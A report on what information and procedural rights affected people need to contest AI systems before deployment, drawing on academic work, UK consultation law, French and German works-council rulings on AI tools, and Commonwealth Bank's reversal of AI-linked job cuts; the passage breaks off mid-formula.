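# What information affected people need to contest an AI system before it is deployed

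## What it takes to contest an AI system before it is used

Public offices, employers and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, sort and advise on people such as benefit claimants, job-seekers and patients. People can object to such a system after it has produced a decision about them, or earlier, while the organisation is still planning to introduce it. Objecting earlier can stop or change the system before it does harm, but people can do this only if they learn enough about the plan in time.

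The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. They are often different bodies, as when a city buys software from a vendor. An affected party is a person or group who will bear the system's effects, whether or not they use it or appear in its data. Contesting a deployment means challenging whether, where or on what conditions the deployer should use the system. Consultation is a process in which a decision-maker must inform people, hear their response and consider it before acting.

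In an invented case, a benefits office plans to give every applicant a score for the risk of fraud and to send high scorers to an investigator before paying them. The office issues only a press release, which promises faster payments and less fraud from the spring. An applicant who reads it can object to the idea of a machine scoring her but to little else, because she does not know what data the score draws on, what a high score would mean for her, or whether the office has already signed the contract.

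If she is given the vendor's technical report instead, she learns that the model is a logistic regression trained on six years of case files, with 41 input variables and 91 per cent accuracy on cases held back for testing. With a statistician's help, she can object to particular inputs, such as recent changes of address, which will pick out people who have fled a violent partner. The accuracy figure is less useful to her than it looks, because if 3 in 100 applicants commit fraud, a system that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate.

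A table of test results by group would help her more. It might show that the system wrongly flags 4 in 100 honest applicants overall and 11 in 100 honest single parents. She could then raise an objection that the office couldn't answer with reassurance. But she still couldn't tell whether the office should drop the plan. Its caseworkers, going by hunch, may wrongly suspect 15 in 100 single parents today, or random checks might find nearly as much fraud as the system would. The three documents don't cover either possibility.

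### Appealing a decision and contesting a deployment

If the office goes ahead and a high score delays her payment, she can appeal. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an appeal needs reason letters that tie the outcome to listed factors, short published deadlines, reviewers with guaranteed access to the record, and remedies that correct a wrong decision. Nearly all of this concerns her own file.

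In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) make the philosophical case for separating challenges to a past decision from challenges to a system's deployment. They distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve. Recourse helps a person get a better decision next time. Contestability, which they define narrowly, gives her information she can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke a past decision. Justification concerns whether using the model is defensible at all, for the whole population it will be used on. In their terms, contesting a deployment is a demand for justification. They deliberately exclude it from "contestability" because they expect it to require different information.

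Huang and Grote's test case is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a model's output would have changed if some input had been different. (The bank would have approved your loan if your income were $5,000 higher.) Such statements are easy to generate and read, and they have become the standard way in machine learning to explain a decision to the person it affects. Huang and Grote find them weak even for appeals, because many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal and the deployer chooses which to disclose. A rejected job applicant may learn that a PhD would have got her an interview but not that being white would have done so too. Checking every combination of forbidden characteristics is difficult because the number of statements grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Huang and Grote propose letting people run a limited number of their own what-if queries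 on the model, with a caseworker's help.

Contesting a deployment is harder still, because before launch there is no refusal to explain. The deployer could run made-up applicants through the model, but individual results would not establish how the model affects a group. Huang and Grote point out that an applicant's race can change her result without the model disadvantaging her group overall, and that a model can unjustly harm a group without harming every member.

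On their account, justification is partly epistemic and partly moral. The epistemic part is the model's track record, meaning how often it errs on data it has not seen and whether the people it will be used on resemble the people in the test. The moral part includes fairness between groups, privacy, the legitimacy of the rules behind the system, and whether what the model predicts is a good stand-in for what matters. Health costs, for instance, are a poor measure of health needs. The burden of proof also moves from the individual, who has to find the error in an appeal, to developers and deployers, who have to show that the model is reliable.

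Huang and Grote add that ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate reliability, so experts should produce the evidence and the public should be assured that it exists and meets proper standards. That seems right about the statistics, but it seems to overlook what affected people may know. Although the benefits applicant cannot audit a regression, she may well know why single parents change address, and an assurance gives her no specific claim to dispute.

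A little notation shows where each kind of challenge bites. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write an algorithmic decision as a threshold rule. Applied to the benefits office, the system flags a person if p̂(x̃) > τ and otherwise leaves her alone. Here x̃ is the recorded data about her, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud given that data, and τ is the cut-off. They identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the deployer's own standards:

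1. wrong data about the person;
2. equally well-supported models that disagree about her;
3. neglected facts that would change the result.

All three concern what the deployer believes about one individual. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside disputes about the deployer's norms, such as whether a given τ leads to too many false accusations, but someone contesting the deployment wants to raise those disputes. The choice of τ determines how many honest applicants will wait for an investigator, and she can hardly argue about that choice without knowing the value of τ and its consequences.

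Specialists in AI regulation and design make a similar distinction. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them, using as a case study the algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to look for welfare fraud. The interviewees thought individual challenges were suited to testing single decisions, while collective challenges were better for testing whether a system is suitable at all. They also distinguished descriptions of how a system works from justifications of why an institution uses it, and expected the justifications to start a political argument. The sample is small, and the experts had to imagine the claimant's perspective.

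### Affected groups as holders of rights

A group needs some standing to bring a collective challenge. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, surveyed European and American laws on data and AI. They found that these laws increasingly provide for consulting the groups that a system affects, often as part of an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured account of what a system does and whom it may harm. The typical wording is only that a company "may involve" outsiders, or should do so "where appropriate". They knew of no law that obliges a company or agency to follow the advice it receives, or that explicitly provides money for affected groups to prepare.

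Kaminski and Malgieri start by asking lawmakers to treat the people whom a system scores as rights-holders rather than stakeholders. A company can weigh a stakeholder's views against those of others, but the people being scored often hold fundamental rights that the system affects, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that these rights should take priority over technological expertise, and that a claim of right brings in courts and human rights law, which a consultation does not.

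They then argue for group rights, including a right to contest an AI system. European data protection law already lets individuals contest certain automated decisions. The group right would depend on showing that a system discriminates against, or otherwise harms, a particular neighbourhood, community or group. One representative challenge could reopen the decisions for everyone in that group, or trigger a regulator's review or even a recall. They also suggest thresholds, so that enough individual challenges would force a new risk assessment and a very high number could end the system's use. They add that a lack of complaints should not count as approval, because the people affected may be unable to complain.

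Most of this assumes that the system is already running. They describe a right to challenge outputs "once they are in place", and complaints can only reach a threshold after the system has made decisions to complain about. For the stage before launch, they propose a veto. If affected people say that a company should not deploy a technology, regulators could require the company to obey. A milder version would make companies report each time they go ahead over an objection.

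Kaminski and Malgieri warn that hard rules could overwhelm small companies, exhaust the groups the rules are meant to help, and let the best-funded groups capture the process. They also doubt that enough political support exists for such rules. The reporting duty looks like the most useful of these proposals for the effort involved, because it requires little of the company and leaves a record that a regulator or a court can use later.

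### What stands in the way

A right to contest an AI system helps only people who can use it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI. It states that contesting a system often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack. That claim is based on earlier research rather than a count of the 43 cases, though some of them illustrate it well.

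In Idaho, a formula cut some people's budgets under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. They wanted to examine the formula, but the state claimed it as a trade secret. They then argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement for the formula. By 2026 the state had still not fully put the replacement in place. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in discrimination suits more generally. Defendants hold the key facts about design, training data and validation, and plaintiffs struggle even to plead a case without them. The computing power and skill needed for independent tests are also unevenly distributed.

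People who contest an AI system before launch are at a disadvantage because the harm has not yet happened. Several of the disputes that Pi and colleagues examined ended within a year because the harm was obvious and an alternative was available. One was the 2020 protest against the algorithm that set A-level grades, the school-leaving results on which British university places depend. Coalitions and publicity were not enough where the harm was still in the future and the demand threatened the institution's core interests, as with facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

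Pi and colleagues suggest that such challengers may do better to gather evidence and secure procedural safeguards first, and press for withdrawal later. This assumes that they can get evidence. The 43 cases also come from public sources, which leave out disputes that ended without publicity, so the usual obstacles are probably worse than those in the cases studied.

Contesting a system takes more than money and lawyers. In a study that resembled a deployment decision, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) asked 24 people with little or no experience of AI to vote on adopting one of two systems, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, each person heard a description of the system and could question a researcher about it for half an hour. Twelve considered a tool developed for Austria's public employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work.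 Six voted against it, five voted for it and one declined to vote. The service had put the real tool on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, without ever using it live. The other twelve participants considered a health wristband for older people, and eleven voted for it.

People who considered the employment tool asked what the service hoped to gain, how it would test and introduce the system, which personal characteristics counted and why, and what would happen to the conversation between counsellor and job-seeker. One asked what options there were for correction. Most questions about training data came up only after the researcher handed over a prepared list.

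After receiving answers, nine people across both systems grew more confident in their decision, but most reported no change in their understanding, and six thought they understood less than before. Several sensed that something was missing but could not say what, and one asked how the researcher would have voted. A deployer that only offers to answer questions will therefore leave gaps, because people cannot ask about facts they do not know exist.

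### Five questions

How far people can contest a planned system depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **What does the deployer disclose?** An appeal needs the reasons for one outcome. A challenge to the deployment needs the system's purpose, what follows from its output, its errors overall and by group, and how it compares with the alternatives, including leaving things as they are.
2. **To whom?** Privacy and algorithmic accountability laws send information to individuals, to the public and to experts, but as Kaminski and Malgieri observe, they seldom direct any to affected groups as groups. Regulators often see a risk assessment that those groups never do.
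3. **When?** Information that arrives after the deployer has signed the contract may still support a complaint, but it comes late for a choice between options.
4. **With what help to understand it?** Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, use the term "nominal transparency" for information that is open to view but that its audience cannot understand or use. Help can mean a plain summary, or an independent expert and the money to pay for one.
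5. **What follows if people object?** The deployer may have to stop, to change the plan, to give reasons for carrying on, or to do nothing.

English public law already imposes versions of several of these requirements on public bodies. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024) sets out the Gunning principles, under which consultation must take place while proposals are still at a formative stage. The public body must give enough reasons for people to consider the plan intelligently and respond, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their answers into account.

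A local tax case shows how much the first question can matter. Haringey, a London borough, planned to reduce the help it gave poorer residents with their council tax, and consulted them only on its preferred option. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), that option was a cut in relief of 18 to 22 per cent for all claimants. Clayton's *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court* (2015) recounts that the council presented the cut as the inevitable consequence of reduced government funding, which disguised the fact that the council had made a choice.

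The UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the council's consultation unlawful. According to Monckton Chambers' *Supreme Court gives judgment in landmark consultation case* (2014), a summary from the winning side, residents should have been given at least an outline of the realistic alternatives and some indication of why the council preferred its scheme. Clayton is more guarded, noting that in Lord Wilson's judgment fairness only "sometimes" requires consultation on options the authority has discarded. A benefits office that described its fraud score but never mentioned random checks would be leaving out an alternative in much the same way.

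The residents won the point, but the court declined to order a fresh consultation because that would have been disproportionate. Not every request for opinions carries these duties. *Seeking views on "sufficiently crystallised" proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025), from the Administrative Court Blog, reports a 2025 Court of Appeal ruling that a public authority does not necessarily bind itself to the Gunning principles when it voluntarily seeks views on a proposal, even a well-formed one at the formative stage. A benefits office with no statutory duty to consult might therefore ask applicants what they think of the score and owe them much less than Haringey owed its residents.

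## French works councils and AI tools suspended by courts

A French company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before it introduces new technology. Employees elect the council, which can study a tool on behalf of the people who will work with it. Since February 2025, judges have ordered an insurer, a trade-press publisher, a public broadcaster and a software company to suspend AI tools because management had skipped the consultation or let staff use the tools before it ended.

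Most of these rulings came from a *juge des référés*, a judge who makes quick provisional orders and can intervene when someone is plainly breaking the law. The judge decides whether management should have consulted the works council first and does not assess the tool's quality.

### What the employer must disclose, and when

EU Directive 2002/14/EC sets minimum rules for informing and consulting employees. Under Article 4, the timing, form and content of the information must allow employee representatives to study it adequately and prepare for consultation. During consultation, the representatives must be able to meet the relevant level of management, give an opinion, and receive a reply with reasons. If a decision is likely to change substantially how people work, the two sides must consult with a view to reaching an agreement, but they are not required to reach one.

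Article L.2312-8 of the French Labour Code requires employers to consult the works council on matters including "the introduction of new technologies" and major changes to working conditions. Article L.2312-15 entitles the council to enough time, precise written information and a reasoned answer to its comments. A judge applied both articles to the broadcaster France Télévisions in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). Under the order, management must consult the council before it takes any decision firm enough to affect how the company runs. It cannot wait until it has worked out the practical measures if discussing them could no longer reopen the decision in principle. When a project proceeds in stages, management must consult before each one.

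The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it stays silent, the law counts that as a negative opinion. The opinion doesn't bind management, so an employer can go ahead even if it is negative, as the law firm Ogletree points out. The consultation gives the council information and some delay. An employer-side note on the legal site Mondaq warns companies to allow for that month or two even when they are only testing a tool.

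A works council that thinks it has received too little information can ask a court to order the employer to provide what is missing. The request does not pause the consultation deadline, but a judge can extend it if the council has had particular difficulty getting the information it needs and applies before the deadline passes. The new period starts when the employer hands over the missing information.

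The council can also appoint an expert when the employer introduces new technology or plans a major change to working conditions. The employer pays 80 per cent of the fee, and the council pays the rest from an operating budget that the employer also funds. French labour law therefore gives employees money to prepare, without any special rule for AI. Kaminski and Malgieri found that data and AI laws lack such funding. An employer who thinks the expert is unnecessary can challenge the appointment in court, and the challenge normally suspends the consultation until the judge rules.

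Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it was in the Idaho Medicaid case. Council members and the expert must keep manufacturing processes secret, and must be discreet about information that is confidential and that the employer has presented as such. The directive lets employers withhold information in specific cases where disclosure would seriously harm the business, but they can usually share an ordinary vendor contract or test report with people who are legally required to keep it confidential. The drawback is that representatives may object to a tool for reasons they cannot fully explain to the other employees.

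Courts draw their power to suspend a tool from the same texts. In Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for civil and labour cases read Article L.2312-8 in the light of the directive. It held that a judge who finds that an employer should have consulted the works council can order the consultation, require the employer to hand over the necessary information, and forbid the measure in the meantime. The case reached the court before most of the AI disputes, and the judge in the France Télévisions case relied on the ruling.

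### When a pilot becomes a deployment

On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre suspended AI tools that an employer had described as a pilot. According to an unofficial copy of the order, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), the employer was the insurer MetLife Europe and the tools were Finovox, Synthesia, Notify, Semji and MetIQ. Finovox checks documents for forgery, and Synthesia generates videos with artificial presenters.

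According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, a note by the law firm CMS, management told the works council about the project in January 2024 but refused its repeated requests for a consultation. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation on 26 September. On 19 November the council went back to court because staff were already using the tools it was being consulted about. It also wanted more time and more documents.

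The company answered that it was still experimenting. But everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, and the whole communications department had trained on Synthesia, according to Ogletree. The pilot had run for several months and had reached all the employees concerned, at least in part. The judge concluded that this was a first implementation and went beyond any experiment the company needed to prepare a finished proposal. He suspended the tools until the consultation closed, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation (the council had asked for €50,000 a day), and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

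The company also argued that the council's time to give an opinion had run out. Because the council had appointed an expert, it had two months, after which the law would count its silence as a negative opinion. The judge rejected this argument because the council had filed its claim about a week before the two months ended.

Maïté Ollivier of CMS, writing in the labour-law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), traces the distinction to a Paris judge's order of January 2024. A company was testing a platform on which staff recorded the time they spent on each task, which the company could then compare with a preset standard time. The judge accepted that an employer need not consult before a preliminary study, but found that this company should have consulted first because it had already decided to introduce a new system of that kind and was using the trial to carry out that decision.

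An employer won on the same distinction two years later. On 10 February 2026, a Paris judge annulled a works council's decision to appoint an expert on Microsoft's Copilot 365, an assistant that answers questions and helps with office tasks. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the trial was to last four months, only volunteers took part, and the company had not yet decided whether to adopt the tool. CMS accepts that a prolonged trial could entitle the council to a consultation, since the tool might otherwise be effectively adopted before the council was consulted.

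The name given to the phase therefore matters little. Judges have considered who is using the tool, whether they chose to, how long the trial lasts and, above all, whether management has already decided to adopt the tool. They have not set a maximum number of users or months. Ollivier thinks the number of employees involved strongly influenced the Nanterre decision, and reads the order as leaving room for trials in which some staff help management compare several products.

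A trial produces some of the best evidence a council could have, such as how often the tool fails and whether it saves any time. A council that gives its opinion before the trial has to rely on the vendor's marketing material, but if it waits, the company may have already trained a department and let the old licence lapse. Consulting the council at each stage is sensible, but a company that wants to avoid the duty has an incentive to describe its first stage as research. CMS mentions recent company agreements under which management informs the council before a test begins. These agreements may prevent some of these lawsuits, though a council that has only been informed has no right to an answer.

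### Writing tools at a press publisher

Infopro Digital, which publishes trade magazines including *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*, spent more than a year running internal working groups on generative AI and giving staff tools built on it. The works councils of two subsidiaries asked to be consulted. According to their account, *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the journalists' union SNJ, management refused on the grounds that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

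On 15 July 2025 a judge in Créteil, south-east of Paris, rejected both reasons. The tools polished the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* calls the order the first to classify an AI tool expressly as a new technology under Article L.2312-8. The judge also found that such tools were likely to affect the working conditions of people who write for a living. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, but let the working groups continue.

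SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) gives the staff representatives' account of what followed. In late August, management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi. The consultation opened at the end of September. Both councils hired the same firm of experts, which worked for two months with a good deal of help from employees. Its reports described the company's plan as largely incomplete, and the staff as poorly informed and untrained. The councils gave negative opinions and asked for a charter on AI use and for regular consultations as the project went on. Management refused both requests, promised a training plan, and switched the two tools back on.

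This is one side's account, written in anger. If it is roughly right, nearly five months after the ruling the councils had gained only two expert reports, a promise of some training and a pause of about three months in the use of two tools. The reports may matter more than that suggests, because the councils can use them in later disputes and had nothing comparable before the consultation. Still, the company went ahead with much the same project after losing in court on every main point.

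The Paris Court of Appeal ruled the same way on 21 May 2026, in case no. 25/13232. The law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes the employer only as a specialist media company. The company had an IT policy regulating the use of general tools such as ChatGPT, and had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet. The assistant transcribed audio and video, corrected and rephrased texts, and suggested headlines. The facts look very much like Infopro's, and appeals from Créteil go to the Paris court, so this may well be the same dispute.

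The appeal court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere in the trade. It did not matter that some journalists had already been using AI on their own initiative. The assistant was available to staff on the intranet and likely to change the nature and amount of their work, so the company should have consulted the works council. The court suspended the tools until it did. This is the most authoritative of the AI rulings so far because it comes from an appeal court, and it greatly weakens the argument that consultation is unnecessary because everyone already uses chatbots.

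### Does the tool have to change the work?

In the France Télévisions case, the judge considered two tools and reached opposite results. Raiponse is a chatbot that answers employees' questions on topics such as leave and pay. The company consulted the central works council before launching it in 2022, and in March 2025 it introduced a second version that ran on a large language model. MedIAGen is a secure platform that gives staff access to commercial generative AI and lets them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the company now wanted to offer it to all staff.

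The judge ordered consultation on MedIAGen and suspended its deployment. Using it was optional, but the company had in its presentation promised efficiency gains through automation, staff would need training before they could log in, and the company had not consulted the council in 2024. By contrast, the judge found that the new version of Raiponse only added topics and documents, with no change likely to affect employees.

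The order's reasoning is weaker on Raiponse. The council feared that a chatbot that interpreted the rules might lead people to give up rights they had. The judge replied that the first version had been right about 85 per cent of the time, so the risk of a wrong answer already existed. But the order contains no accuracy figure for the new version, and a language model can make different mistakes and word them more persuasively. It is also odd that the judge treated generative AI as plainly new on the other platform but as an upgrade in Raiponse.

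A judge in Nanterre gave more weight to how the employer would use the software. Staff in two business units of CS Group, an information-systems company with about 2,000 employees in France, used a program called Whoz to record their skills and generate CVs. When the licence expired, the company chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. It argued that Whoz already contained AI and that the new programs did much the same things. The judge accepted most of this argument but still ordered a consultation in the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026).

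Two changes decided the case. The new programs would cover every employee, whereas Whoz had covered two units, and their data would feed into annual appraisals, training plans and the choice of who works on which project. The evidence came largely from management's own statements. At a meeting on 17 September 2025, management had told the council that managers would encourage people to use the tools and that adoption would be "inevitable". The minutes contradicted its claim in court that use was voluntary. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that effects on work now count for more than technical novelty, and describes some of the reasoning in these orders as legally debatable.

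The second ground of the Copilot ruling, issued twelve days later, also concerned effects. The assistant was not meant for particular tasks or posts and did not change how the company organised work. The council had warned that jobs might require less skill or disappear and that work might intensify, but the judge found this too hypothetical. He added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health.

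That ruling is narrower than its title in the employers' press suggests. The council had based its claim on a major change to working conditions, which is a separate ground in the code from the introduction of new technology. It might have done better on the new technology ground, for which the France Télévisions judge had required only that the technology be likely to affect employees in some way, though CMS thinks it would have lost on either.

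The cases suggest that an employer must consult the works council when two conditions are met. The employer must have in substance decided to use a tool, or already be using it on the scale it intends. It must also be foreseeable that the tool will change something for employees, such as the content of their work, how managers assess them or what they need to learn. How advanced the AI is matters much less. A replacement with no better technology can require consultation if managers start using its results, while an upgrade to an existing tool may not if the work stays the same.

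Employers' lawyers accept much of this but dispute how little a council has to show. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, makes the fullest case in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. Until 2017 the code required consultation when new technology might affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current text omits that list, and the France Télévisions judge inferred that a council need not show any particular kind of effect. Loiseau replies that the old list mainly divided the work between two bodies that the 2017 reform merged. In his view a council must still point to a concrete and foreseeable risk, and cannot begin a consultation without one and rely on the expert to find it.

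He objects in particular that the judge ordered a consultation while admitting that the effects of MedIAGen were not precisely known. Hundreds of people had been using the platform for months, long enough to learn its effects. He also argues that suspending a tool makes sense only while management can still take the council's opinion into account, because a pause always has drawbacks.

The last point is sound, and the judge addressed it by noting that the council's opinion could still enrich the final decision. The point about the 800 users also has some merit, because the council represents them and could have asked them. But as a general rule, Loiseau's standard would require the council to describe a tool's effects before it had any right to the employer's documents describing them. The council at CS Group succeeded partly because managers had talked freely at a meeting, and more cautious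 managers would have given it much less information.

The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) did not involve AI, but it shows how limited disclosure can affect a works council's access to an expert. Konbini, a digital media company, planned to dismiss nine people, including eight journalists, a quarter of those in its newsroom. The works council wanted an expert to study the effects on remaining staff. Management's information note did not cover any reorganisation or the effects on health and working conditions. The court upheld the refusal of an expert because the plan was still only preliminary when the council voted. An employer that discloses little at the start may therefore find it easier to resist an expert, although the council can try again once the plan is firmer.

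### What a council can ask for

The France Télévisions order reproduces the list of information that the council wanted on each tool. It is long and fairly typical of what an expert would request:

- the purpose of the project, its timetable and its budget;
- the tasks and posts that will change, and the effects on workload and hours;
- any jobs that the company expects to cut or create, and plans for redeployment;
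- new skills, training and support for the staff affected;
- the tool's functions and limits, its decision criteria, how autonomously it works and how humans control it;
- the data that go in, any data-protection impact assessment, and measures to keep answers reliable;
- effects on stress, surveillance and mental load;
- contracts with suppliers, including how they will maintain and update the system;
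- environmental effects.

The judge refused the council's request for information at that stage because the consultation had not yet begun, and a council can complain of missing information only once it has. The Nanterre judge likewise declined to order CS Group to answer the council's expert, because that claim belonged to a different procedure. A council whose employer resists may therefore have to sue twice, first to open the consultation and then to obtain the information it needs.

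The list also omits the error rate, which was the figure missing from the argument about Raiponse, though it includes a question about how the company keeps answers reliable. It has no question about what other options the company considered, including doing without the tool. The code doesn't stop a council from asking about either, but an employer can answer the whole list and still present the project as the only choice, much as Haringey did with its council tax scheme.

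Some of the most useful questions require no technical training. In *Introduction de l'IA*, a guide for council members, Logeais (2026) suggests asking which jobs will involve the tool, for exactly which tasks and how often during the day. She writes that an employer who cannot answer usually has not settled the scope of the project, rather than having something to hide, and that is also useful to know. She also suggests asking which data leave the company, where the supplier stores them and for how long, whether they are used to train its model, and what happens when an employee types in personal details about a colleague. These questions would have helped the volunteers in the referendum study by Schmude and colleagues.

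Despax (2026), in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA*, notes that the code requires every compulsory consultation to cover environmental consequences. She suggests that councils rely on this requirement when management claims that the AI is merely a new tool, an experiment or a technical upgrade. That seems optimistic, because the requirement applies only to measures on which the employer must already consult. The council would still have to show first that the AI is such a measure.

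The works council's formal right to consultation can also delay what everyone else learns. In May 2026, a staff committee at France Télévisions heard about tests of AI tools. According to minutes by the union SUD FTV (2026), the committee would not get the fuller report on the tests and their method first, because the company was keeping it for the central works council's consultation at the end of the month.

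Unions allege that employers have continued to deploy AI without consultation. On 30 September 2026, a managers' union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal warning that management was introducing AI without informing or consulting elected representatives. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that this obliged management to meet the union within five working days. Three weeks later, Fabien Renaud of the union told Redon (2026), in *IA à la RATP*, that there was still no official dialogue on the subject. No court has ruled on the complaint, and the union had a reason to publicise it because workplace elections opened on 19 October.

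### Germany: a veto over monitoring

German works councils have stronger rights on two of these points. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, amended in 2021, treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer has to pay for the expert and can dispute who is chosen and what the work should cost, but not whether the council needs one. Section 87 requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A German employer in CS Group's position would probably have needed its council's agreement, whereas CS Group only had to obtain its council's opinion.

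A German works council's veto depends on monitoring, which generative AI does not always involve. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it in a browser through their own private accounts, so the employer could not monitor what they did there. The council therefore had no right to block the tool, although it might change the work of everyone who used it. French law gives a council less power in such a case, but that power depends on whether employees' work will change, which is closer to what they care about.

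## The Commonwealth Bank voice bot and a disputed claim about call volumes

Australia has no works councils. Employees rely on unions and on consultation clauses in their terms of employment, and those clauses generally apply only after the employer has made a decision. The Finance Sector Union still got Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, to reverse 45 job cuts in August 2025 that the bank had attributed to an AI phone system. The bank had told the union that the system was reducing calls, while staff said they were getting more.

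### From the launch to the reversal

The voice bot went live on the bank's inbound enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, it identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist when necessary. The bank said that automating simple queries let its staff focus on complex ones.

In late July the bank briefed the Finance Sector Union on a round of job cuts. Seniors Discount Club's *Commonwealth Bank replaces dozens of call centre jobs with AI chatbot*, a repost of ABC News coverage, reports that this was the first time a bank had told the union it was cutting jobs because of AI. The union called an urgent meeting for 29 July. Its notice, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, says the bank was cutting 90 roles and the bot would replace 45 of them. The others included messaging specialists, a job the bank also had people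 doing in India.

Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, citing the union, puts the claimed reduction at 2,000 calls a week. Union members disputed it, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. In August the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

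The bank reversed its decision to cut the roles on 21 August, after a three-week "review" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

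The bank's statement doesn't mention calls, but the union said management had failed to allow for an increase in calls that would continue over several months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises reporting by the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded workloads had risen. Staff therefore seem to have been right about the direction of change, though neither side gave a count of calls in its statements.

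### What an Australian employer must disclose

Most Australian employees get their minimum conditions from an award, which covers an industry or occupation, or from an enterprise agreement negotiated with their employer. The standard award clause on major workplace change applies once an employer has made "a definite decision" to change its production, programme, organisation, structure or technology in a way likely to affect employees significantly. Significant effects include dismissals, retraining and changes in the skills the employer needs.

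The employer must then notify the affected employees and any representatives, and start discussions as soon as practicable. The discussions cover the change, its likely effects and ways to avoid or reduce the harm. The employer must provide all relevant information in writing, including the nature of the change and its expected effects on employees, and promptly consider what they say in reply. It can withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be against the employer's interests.

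Enterprise agreements must also contain a consultation clause. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, says in *AI* (2026) that many union-negotiated agreements require consultation before the employer decides, or have specific requirements for AI. For everyone else, it says the employer must consult once it has decided to introduce AI but before it does so.

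That starting point is later than in France, so an employer can treat the tool and the job cuts as separate decisions. A company could install a phone bot in June, conclude in July that it needs fewer people, and consult about the redundancies after the bot has started answering calls. The dates at Commonwealth Bank fit that pattern.

The clause is also weak on written information. "All relevant information" is broad enough to include call volumes when the employer is cutting jobs because of them, but the clause doesn't mention performance data or alternatives. An employer could also try to withhold call volumes as confidential, although weekly totals for a phone line would be of little use to a competitor.

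Redundancy law gave the union a stronger way to contest the bank's claim about call volumes. Under the Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operations have changed, and only if it has met any duty to consult. An employer that fails either test loses a defence against unfair dismissal claims. The bank had used its claim about calls to help justify ending 45 people's employment, so it might have had to defend that claim before a tribunal. If the bank had claimed only that the bot made life easier for customers, staff could have disagreed but would have had nowhere to challenge that claim.

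### How staff could test the claim

Most people affected by an AI system know less about its performance than the organisation using it. The bank's employees didn't know the bot's error rate, but they could check the bank's claim without it because the claim was about their own workload. If it was true, they should have been less busy, and they could compare that with the overtime on offer and with who was answering the phones.

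The two sides may have been talking about different numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff were taking 50,000 calls a week when the bot began to deal with 2,000 of them, and that demand then grew by 3,000. The bot has removed 2,000 calls, just as the bank says. Staff are now taking 51,000, just as they say. Whether the bank still needs its employees depends on the work left for them, which is roughly

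W = (N − B + R) × t

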